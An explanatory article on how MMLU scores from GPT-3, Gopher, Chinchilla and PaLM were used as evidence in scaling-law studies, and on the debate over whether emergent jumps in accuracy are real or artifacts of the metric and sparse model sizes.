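# MMLU in studies of scaling laws and emergent abilities

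## What MMLU measures, and how the Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM reports used it

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Over the next two years, the laboratories with the largest models published their MMLU scores, which became evidence about what a language model gains when its makers spend more on training it.

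### How the exam works

Models overtook human scores on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted questions that people have to study to answer. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination. The test set contains 14,079 of these, with at least 100 in each subject. Every question has four answer options.

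Testers usually run MMLU "5-shot", which means the prompt contains a line naming the subject, five solved questions from that subject, the question to answer, and the word "Answer:", in that order. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the tester takes whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the model's answer. MMLU accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter is correct. A question counts the same whether the model gives the correct letter 99%, or gives it 30% and each of the others slightly less.

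Five examples show the format but hardly teach the subject. MMLU is designed for models that have already picked up the knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict web pages, books and other text. But practice at answering questions also affects scores. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), had been trained further on other question-answering datasets and scored 48.9%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters but no such practice, and scored 43.9%. Even a UnifiedQA with 60 million parameters scored about 29.3%, compared with 26.0% for a GPT-3 with 13 billion. A comparison of model sizes therefore isolates the effect of size only if all the models have had the same practice.

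Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without having a panel of experts sit the exam. They used the 95th percentile score of real test-takers where an exam had published one (around 87% for the medical licensing questions) and made an educated guess elsewhere. GPT-3 scored 25.9% at 2.7 billion parameters, 24.9% at 6.7 billion, 26.0% at 13 billion and 43.9% at 175 billion. Later writers interpreted this pattern as the sudden emergence of an ability.

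Since a quarter of the marks come free, it helps to rescale:

rescaled score = (accuracy − 25) / (100 − 25)

DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% accuracy in 2021, which is 35/75, or 47%, of the way from guessing (25%) to a perfect score. On the same scale, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25%, the crowd workers' 34.5% becomes 13%, and the expert estimate becomes 86%. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives the rescaled score. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly. A model that always ruled out two of the four options and guessed between the others would score 50%, or 33% rescaled, without being sure of a single answer.

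### Why predicting the loss is not enough

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave laboratories a way to forecast a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token, before training it. The researchers trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a power law as parameters, data or computation grew. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. In theirs, when data is ample, loss is proportional to *N* to the power −0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

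Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

with *D* the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as much again, which gives two plus four. For a fixed budget, then, a larger model means less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending mostly on size: with ten times the compute, their fitted exponents call for a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text.

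A laboratory that can predict its loss this well still wants a downstream benchmark, a test of what the finished model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with medicine or law. It also depends on how the model splits text into tokens and on the prediction task it was trained on. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) continued training a Google model on a different prediction task. The old and new losses were not comparable, so they judged the result by task scores and urged that scaling studies always include them.

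A model's loss also doesn't determine its task score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that performance followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a more hopeful result from earlier work, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, across sizes and even architectures, if their training data is the same. Each laboratory assembles its own data, so this result doesn't apply to most comparisons between laboratories. Those comparisons can instead use an exam such as MMLU, which anyone can run on any model.

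### Gopher: one recipe at six sizes

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) came close to a controlled experiment on model size. At DeepMind, they trained a model family, meaning models of different sizes built by one recipe. Its six members range from 44 million parameters to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. Each processed 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code, though a few settings, such as the learning rate, changed with size. Because the number of tokens was fixed, compute rose in step with parameters, so the series shows the combined effect of a larger model and more training compute.

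Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU. The next largest model in its family, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 29.5%, and two smaller ones scored 27.3% and 25.7%. Random guessing would score about 25%. On a scale where that is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 6% and Gopher scored 47%.

Gains varied widely by subject. Between the 7.1-billion-parameter model and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 83.3% in Marketing, from 31.4% to 81.8% in High School Psychology and from 24.0% to 69.0% in Medical Genetics, all subjects in which remembering facts helps a lot. In College Physics it rose only from 20.6% to 34.3%. It fell from 28.0% to 25.0% in Abstract Algebra and barely changed in High School Mathematics, from 23.0% to 23.7%. Gopher beat every smaller model in its family on the 55 subjects other than Abstract Algebra and High School Mathematics.

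Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. They also wrote that scale appeared to hurt in the two exceptional subjects, but the scores don't support that claim. A model that guesses on 100 questions will score within about four points of 25% only two times in three, so a three-point fall in Abstract Algebra is within the noise. The absence of a gain is a solid finding, because noise of that size could not have hidden a rise like the one in Marketing. But the scoring method must be part of the reason for it, since the tester reads off the answer letter directly after the question and the model has no space to work through a calculation.

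Comparisons with GPT-3 are even less controlled. Gopher scored 16 points higher, but it also had more parameters, different training text and a different prompt, which introduced the questions as answered by "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI". In *LLaMA*, a report on a later family of models from Meta, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) suggested that books explain part of the lead. Gopher was trained on many books, and it scored about the same as GPT-3 on other benchmarks. Nobody had tested that suggestion by training Gopher without the books.

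### Chinchilla: the same compute, spent differently

Gopher followed the habit that Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged, a very large model on a moderate amount of text. A second DeepMind team asked whether the same money could have bought something better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and varied both the size and the length of training. One of their three analyses fitted the loss to this formula:

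*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added error from having too few parameters, and the third is the added error from having too little training text. With compute *C* ≈ 6*ND* fixed, enlarging the model reduces the second term but increases the third, so the sum is lowest at an intermediate model size. All three analyses found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. Ten times the compute should go to a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times as much text.

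Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' different result to a training schedule of fixed length, which made shorter runs look worse than they should have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to how the two studies counted parameters. The earlier study left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and the later one included them. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues tested six ways of counting in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. All six gave a reasonable law, which suggests that the choice is minor, at least in models of this size. Careful tuning of the training settings mattered far more, and no law was visible when only 4 or 16 settings were tried at each size.

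Under the new scaling rule, Gopher was much too large for its compute budget, and the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as many. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU (67.5% in the paper's abstract), compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well on two, and worse on four (College Mathematics, Econometrics, Moral Scenarios and Formal Logic).

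Chinchilla's MMLU score was a real test of the scaling recipe, because the team had fitted its formulas only to loss, on models far smaller than Chinchilla. The loss might not have followed the formulas at larger scale, or a lower loss might not have improved exam scores. Chinchilla's gain of 7.6 points over Gopher, on some 14,000 questions, is many times what chance in the choice of questions could produce. The result was also evidence against using parameter count to measure progress, since Chinchilla was the smaller model.

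Chinchilla also predicted held-out text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because of possible leakage, where test passages also occur in the training data. A model may predict such a passage well simply because it was trained on it, and Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues were less concerned about leakage on MMLU.

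Most MMLU questions come from documents or websites that print the answers on a separate page, so a model that had seen a question in training would not necessarily have seen its answer beside it. Hendrycks and colleagues also checked GPT-3 for signs of memorisation. Memorised questions should be highly predictable to the model and answered accurately, but across subjects, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.43 without examples in the prompt, −0.56 with them). This is evidence against memorisation in GPT-3 in 2020, but it is weaker evidence about Chinchilla, because Chinchilla's training corpus was not built to match GPT-3's and the questions had been on the open web all along.

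Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and tokenizer from Gopher, and a somewhat different mix of sources. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the new optimiser improved both the loss and later task performance, so it may account for some of the 7.6-point gain. These changes probably did not account for most of it.

### PaLM: a third point on the curve

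Google's 2022 PaLM language models came in three sizes. Touvron and colleagues, who use them as baselines for their own models, list MMLU scores of 25.4% at 8 billion parameters, 53.7% at 62 billion and 69.3% at 540 billion. Tay and colleagues also give 69.3% for the largest model.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU accuracy | Way from guessing to perfect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 26.0% | 1% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
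| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% | 25% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Gopher family | 7.1 billion | 29.5% | 6% | Rae and colleagues |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 60.0% | 47% | Rae and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.6% | 57% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 25.4% | under 1% | Touvron and colleagues |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 53.7% | 38% | Touvron and colleagues |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 69.3% | 59% | Touvron and colleagues |

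The PaLM series adds a middle point. In the GPT-3 and Gopher families, only the largest model scores far above chance, so it is unclear whether the climb had just begun or was already slowing. PaLM's scores start to climb somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters and climb more slowly afterwards. They rose 28 points from the smallest model to the middle one, which has nearly eight times the parameters, and 16 points from the middle model to the largest, which is nearly nine times bigger again.

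Comparing PaLM with other model families also shows that size alone is a poor guide to MMLU scores. PaLM 8B scored below the slightly smaller Gopher model. PaLM 62B scored ten points higher than GPT-3 with similar training compute (about 296 × 10²¹ FLOP for PaLM 62B, by the count of Tay and colleagues, and about 315 × 10²¹ for GPT-3, by the 6*ND* formula). PaLM 540B used more than four times Chinchilla's compute but beat it by less than two points, much as one would expect from the Chinchilla recipe for a model with so many parameters relative to its data. Longer training at a fixed size also helped. Touvron and colleagues list PaLM 62B at 55.1% and a version trained for longer at 62.8%.

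Models from different laboratories can also score differently when their parameter and token counts nearly match. Meta's largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla, but scored 63.4%, about four points lower. Touvron and colleagues again suspected that the cause was their use of far fewer books. Small changes in training also affect the score. Tay and colleagues raised PaLM 540B's score from 69.3% to 70.7% with 0.16% more training on their altered prediction task. Gaps of a few points between models from different laboratories are therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale.

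### What the reports leave open

Each of these scores comes from a single training run. Measuring how much a score varies with the random seed would mean paying for a second run, and none of the reports includes one for its largest model. The measurement itself also varies slightly, as the two figures for the ordinary PaLM 62B, 53.7% and 55.1%, appear in different tables of the same paper.

The model sizes are also few and far apart. Hoffmann and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their work: they had only two comparable large-scale runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate scales. In the Gopher family, the decisive gap is from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters, a factor of 39. A smooth S-shaped curve would fit those points as well as a sudden step.

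Outside researchers could do little to fill the gaps because the models were private. Hendrycks and colleagues had been able to query GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid API and read the probability it gave each answer letter. For Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, other researchers had only the published accuracies. They could not train a model of intermediate size in the same way, or check whether the probability of the right answer rose with size among the smaller models while accuracy stayed near 25%.

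## Published MMLU scores as evidence of emergence, and the objection that the metric creates the jump

Because the largest models were private, outside researchers could only interpret the published MMLU scores. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used the Gopher and GPT-3 scores as one of three examples of an ability that appears abruptly while pretraining loss falls smoothly. They explained that a single task is a tiny part of what a language model can do, so performance on it is harder to predict, just as one day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. This explanation fits three-digit addition, another of their examples, better than MMLU, which is already an average over 57 subjects and should be among the smoother measures.

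### The jump as Wei and colleagues described it

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined emergence in a way that later writers argue about. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They inferred that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, they looked for scores that stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

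"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots performance on eight tasks, including MMLU, against training compute. The MMLU plot uses the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models. According to the paper, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better. The paper suggests that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require a model past this threshold, unless it can look things up in an external memory.

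An older result already counted against a strict threshold. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, had outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU. Wei and colleagues put the training compute of the 11-billion-parameter T5 at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's. Any threshold near 10²³ FLOP therefore applies only to models without such fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues also wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall with better data or training methods.

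They also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity instead of compute, using WikiText-103, a standard collection of general text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. If the jump were an artifact of plotting against compute, it might have disappeared, but the plot looked much the same. This is weaker support than it seems, because compute and perplexity are closely correlated in the Gopher and Chinchilla families, and the same few models appear on both plots.

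In an appendix, Wei and colleagues split MMLU into its four broad categories. From the 7-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models to the largest, social science and the humanities gained most and STEM gained least. The GPT-3 scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published partly fit this pattern. From the second-largest model to the largest, social science rose 25 points and STEM 12, but the humanities rose only 14. All four categories start near chance and rise across the same interval, so the split shows which subjects benefit most from scale but not how suddenly they improve.

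### The missing model sizes

The interval is very wide. For each family, the table shows the last model scoring near chance and the next larger model. The compute ratios come from the training figures Wei and colleagues list.

| Family | Last model near chance | Next model | Growth in parameters | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13-fold | 14-fold |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39-fold | 43-fold |
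| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10-fold | 66-fold |
| PaLM (not in the plot) | 8 billion | 62 billion | 8-fold | 8-fold |

The Chinchilla pair differs in more than size, since the smaller model trained on 199 billion tokens and the larger on 1.34 trillion. PaLM would have strengthened the case for a late rise, because its smallest model used 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, well above the 10²² mark, and still scored close to chance. But even PaLM leaves an eightfold gap in compute where the shape of the curve is unknown. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary for general readers, says that no model showed smooth improvement on this task. Each family had only one model above the gap, so smooth improvement would have been hard to detect.

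How predictable the jump was depends on the curve fitted to the scores of the three smaller Gopher models (25.7%, 27.3% and 29.5%). A straight line, with scores plotted against the logarithm of compute, gives about 35% at Gopher's compute, 25 points too low. S-shaped curves that rise from 25% to 100% and pass within about three-quarters of a point of all three scores give about 40% to 70%, a range that includes Gopher's 60%. The jump could therefore be the steep part of an ordinary S-curve, but nobody could have predicted how steep it would be from scores so close to chance.

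Extrapolation was easier for people who had already seen a model score above chance. In September 2021, when results for GPT-3 and UnifiedQA were already available, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, according to Rae and colleagues. Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, and Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast in March 2022. The forecasters expected a large rise, but it came more than a year sooner than they predicted.

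### How scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their derivation starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that, within a model family, the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* positive and α negative

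The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives that probability:

*p*(*N*) = exp(−loss(*N*))

It climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long, as in the sum of two large numbers, and that the model scores a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

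accuracy(*N*) ≈ *p*(*N*)^*L*

If three models get each token right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, their accuracies on a five-token answer are about 3%, 17% and 59%. Per-token accuracy rises in two equal steps, but the curve for whole-answer accuracy looks flat and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct the answer. It is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p* is the per-token accuracy. For the same three models it gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which form a straight line. They concede that the independence assumption is false, but use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

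A multiple-choice question with a one-token answer needs a different argument, because with *L* = 1 the formula reduces to *p* itself. Here the distortion comes from a threshold, because only the most probable letter counts. If a model gives the correct letter 30%, one wrong letter 34% and the other two 18% each, it scores 0. A slightly better model that gives the correct letter 34% and that wrong letter 30% scores 1. The Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, improves only from 0.67 to 0.59 (a perfect answer gives 0, and spreading the probability evenly over the four letters gives 0.75).

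Schaeffer and colleagues add two causes. A test may have too few questions to detect the low but real accuracy of small models. And if researchers have tested few large models, a gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump.

### What the rescoring experiments found

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size, but when they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that every model had above-chance accuracy, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the task.

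However, only four model sizes were available, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Four points are weak evidence for whether a curve is smooth or sharp. The extra test questions provide stronger evidence, because they show directly that a score that appeared to be zero was small but positive.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Using a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, they found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under either the right-or-wrong multiple-choice grade or exact string match, which requires the whole output to be correct. This suggests that the metric contributes to the jump, but the figure would be unremarkable if most of the tasks without a jump also used those two metrics.

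Schaeffer and colleagues' test closest to MMLU used LaMDA, a Google model family whose BIG-Bench outputs were public. They picked multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Wei and colleagues count 13 sizes of LaMDA, so a smooth curve is stronger evidence here than it is with four GPT-3 models.

But a model's Brier score can improve without the model knowing more. A model that puts all its probability on a random letter averages 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, although both have an accuracy of 25%. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar effect in LaMDA the year before. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for both the right and wrong options because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at a certain scale, where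 accuracy also rose. A smooth Brier curve can therefore reflect both a gradual loss of overconfidence and a later gain in knowledge.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. The experiment shows that a threshold can create a jump, but not that one created any particular jump in a language model.

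### Applying the argument to MMLU

Schaeffer and colleagues used MMLU as an illustration, reprinting the MMLU curve from Ganguli and colleagues beside results from networks that classify handwritten characters. Those networks improved smoothly on single characters, but their curve bent like the MMLU curve when they had to classify three in a row correctly. The curves are similar only in shape, because an MMLU answer is one letter and nothing in the exam corresponds to getting three in a row right.

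Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore MMLU. They had no access to Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM, and although they could query GPT-3, they used it only for arithmetic.

Too little test data is a poor explanation for the jump in the MMLU average. If a model guesses on *n* questions with four options each, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*)

For random guessing on the 14,079 four-choice test questions, the standard error of the score is about 0.4 percentage points. It is at most 0.6 if all 57 subjects count equally, since each has at least 100 questions. GPT-3's 26.0% at 13 billion parameters was therefore close to chance, and a larger test would not have produced a score like 35%. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model, at 29.5%, was clearly above 25%. Wei and colleagues described such a model as no better than guessing, which overlooks a small ability that the test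 was large enough to detect.

Scores on single subjects are noisier than the overall score. On a subject with 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.3 points, and if a model guessed on all 57 subjects, about three of its scores would land more than 8 points from 25%. This matters for Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which counts 51 MMLU subjects as separate emergent abilities, seven appearing in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 44 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the 44 gains are far too large to be noise, but the seven in the smaller model are less certain.

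The four Gopher models, from smallest to largest, scored 38.4%, 25.5%, 47.2% and 50.0% on High School Statistics, one of those seven. Sampling error would not normally produce swings that large. One possible cause is an uneven answer key, since a model that always picks the same letter scores that letter's share of the correct answers.

The threshold in multiple-choice grading could still explain a jump in average accuracy, but only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same scale. The threshold guarantees a jump on each question, but if some questions change at one billion parameters and others at a hundred billion, the average over 14,000 questions will rise gradually. Many answers could change together if small models favour one letter whatever the question. Modest gains in knowledge would then change few answers until they outweighed this bias, after which many would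 change at about the same scale. The published accuracies can't show whether this happened.

Other benchmarks also suggest that the metric alone does not explain the jump. Hendrycks and colleagues compared MMLU with HellaSwag, a test of common sense also scored by accuracy. Small models started well above chance on HellaSwag and improved more steadily with size. MMLU's content or question format must account for the difference.

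That leaves the missing model sizes, which can make a gradual climb look like a step whatever the score on the vertical axis.

### Replies, and what remains in dispute

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation before Schaeffer and colleagues developed it. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers, and showed that LaMDA's loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while its accuracy was still flat. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks such as MMLU, which have no intermediate steps to credit. This is a good answer to the *p*^*L* argument, but it doesn't address the threshold argument, which applies to classification tasks in particular.

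Jason Wei replied to the critics at more length in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, where he argued that people usually want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37, even though it is close to 38. MMLU likewise gives no credit for nearly choosing the right letter. This is a reason to care about accuracy, but the underlying probabilities could still have risen gradually all along.

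Wei's stronger point is that if a smooth measure such as the probability of the correct answer improves in small models, researchers should be able to use it to predict when accuracy will rise sharply. He had seen no substantial evidence of anyone doing so. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford researchers had not explained how to tell in advance which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when.

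Wei also responded to the objection about missing model sizes. He wrote that even if a dense series of models would trace a continuous curve, scores are flat below some size, and extrapolating from the flat part does not predict the rise. This is only partly true for MMLU, because the Gopher scores were already rising slowly. He added that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. The MMLU plot cannot show this, because its smallest gap in compute is 14-fold.

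In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues were more cautious in the limitations section of their paper, where they wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. They also allowed that human preferences, which arguably determine the best metric, might have thresholds.

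The two sides are partly arguing about different properties. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the mirage argument as weakening the claim that the behaviour is unpredictable, while leaving right-or-wrong metrics legitimate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested, and illustrates the objection with smooth curves for loss and token probability. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues had no such curves for MMLU.

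## Experiments on whether the jump in MMLU accuracy is real

From 2024, several teams had access to answer probabilities from models at many levels of accuracy between guessing and a good score, which the earlier debate had lacked. Some teams trained the models themselves, and others used checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. A checkpoint from halfway through a run is a weaker version of the same model, so a single run can supply dozens of points on a curve, compared with four from the Gopher family.

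### Three models that leave chance at the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Each model processed 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss rather than model size or compute.

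MMLU accuracy stayed around 25% in all three models until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually, without a step. The points from the three models lay on one curve, so a small model after long training scored the same as a larger one after short training if their losses matched. Because loss falls as models grow, the same bend in the curve would look like a jump in a model family with few sizes.

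Du and colleagues also found the bend when they rescored the checkpoints by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. On both metrics, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it stayed worse than 0.75, the score for giving all four choices equal probability. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth Brier curves in the 2023 mirage paper also include improvement that is still worse than guessing. If those plots divide each score by the number of options, as the unusually low values suggest, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown.

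The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, and the MMLU result comes from only three training runs. The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, but all of them stayed close to chance on MMLU. They could not check the bend on other developers' models, because the largest model in Pythia, an open family often used for such research, never beats chance on MMLU, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints.

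### How the wrong options weaken the link with compute

If loss is so predictable, it is odd that exam scores computed from the same kind of probabilities are not. Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author of the mirage paper, took up this problem with a new team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five open model families with up to 13 billion parameters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, treating each MMLU subject separately. They followed the score on every question through four stages:

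1. The log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it among everything it could write next.
2. That probability itself, *p*(correct).
3. The correct answer's share among the options, *p*(correct) divided by the sum of *p* over all the options.
4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

At each stage they measured how well a question's score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. Their example was ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. At the first stage, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the log probability to a probability doesn't change a rank correlation, because the order of the models stays the same. Dividing that probability by the total for all the answer options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about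 40%, and grading answers as right or wrong lowered it further. Using the Brier score instead of the normalized probability made little difference, so the Brier score does not restore predictability, even though it smoothed the curves in 2023.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and three models of increasing size give the answer letters these probabilities. The remaining probability goes to tokens that are not answer letters.

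| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Log-likelihood of B | −2.30 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| B's share among the options | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| Brier score | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between the small and medium models, the probability of B triples, but so does the probability of every other letter. The medium model is more likely to reply with a letter but no better at choosing the right one, so B's share of the letters' total probability, the Brier score and accuracy don't change. Between the medium and large models, B's probability rises much less, but C's falls slightly, so B overtakes C and the score for the question changes from 0 to 1. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of wrong answers such as C, as well as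 the correct answer, on each question.

The probability a model gives to the wrong options is hard to predict from the probability it gives to the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that both tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was competing with the correct answer.

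The four stages lost correlation in the same order in more than 80% of the team's comparisons, which makes the mechanism convincing in general. The result is less informative about MMLU, because Pythia's models all score near chance on it. If no model in a family can do the exam, accuracy won't track compute however anyone processes the probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why forecasts fail but do not supply one that works. They had scores for whole families, but did not fit curves to the weaker models and check them on the stronger ones.

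### Practice at the task moves the jump

The medium model in the table got better at taking the exam without learning anything about the subject. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested how much this kind of improvement matters in real models. They collected 56 base models (models without the later training that produces a chatbot), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones.

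The researchers then trained every model on the same data, making three passes over about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. The gap shrank to half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the original gap to similar training that newer models had already received. Several developers had begun to mix instructions and question-answer text into pretraining, or to choose their training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

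To test how practice affects emergence, they fitted a line to the older models only. The line is flat at chance accuracy up to some amount of compute and then rises with the logarithm of compute. They also fitted a straight line to the same models. For the straight line, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Practice questions | Compute at which accuracy leaves chance (FLOP) | R² of a straight line |
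|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Practice moved the bend down by a factor of about 23, from the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. Some bend remains because the smallest models still score at chance, but most of the flat stretch is gone. Changing the metric alone did not move the bend, as the Brier score still improved sharply at the original scale.

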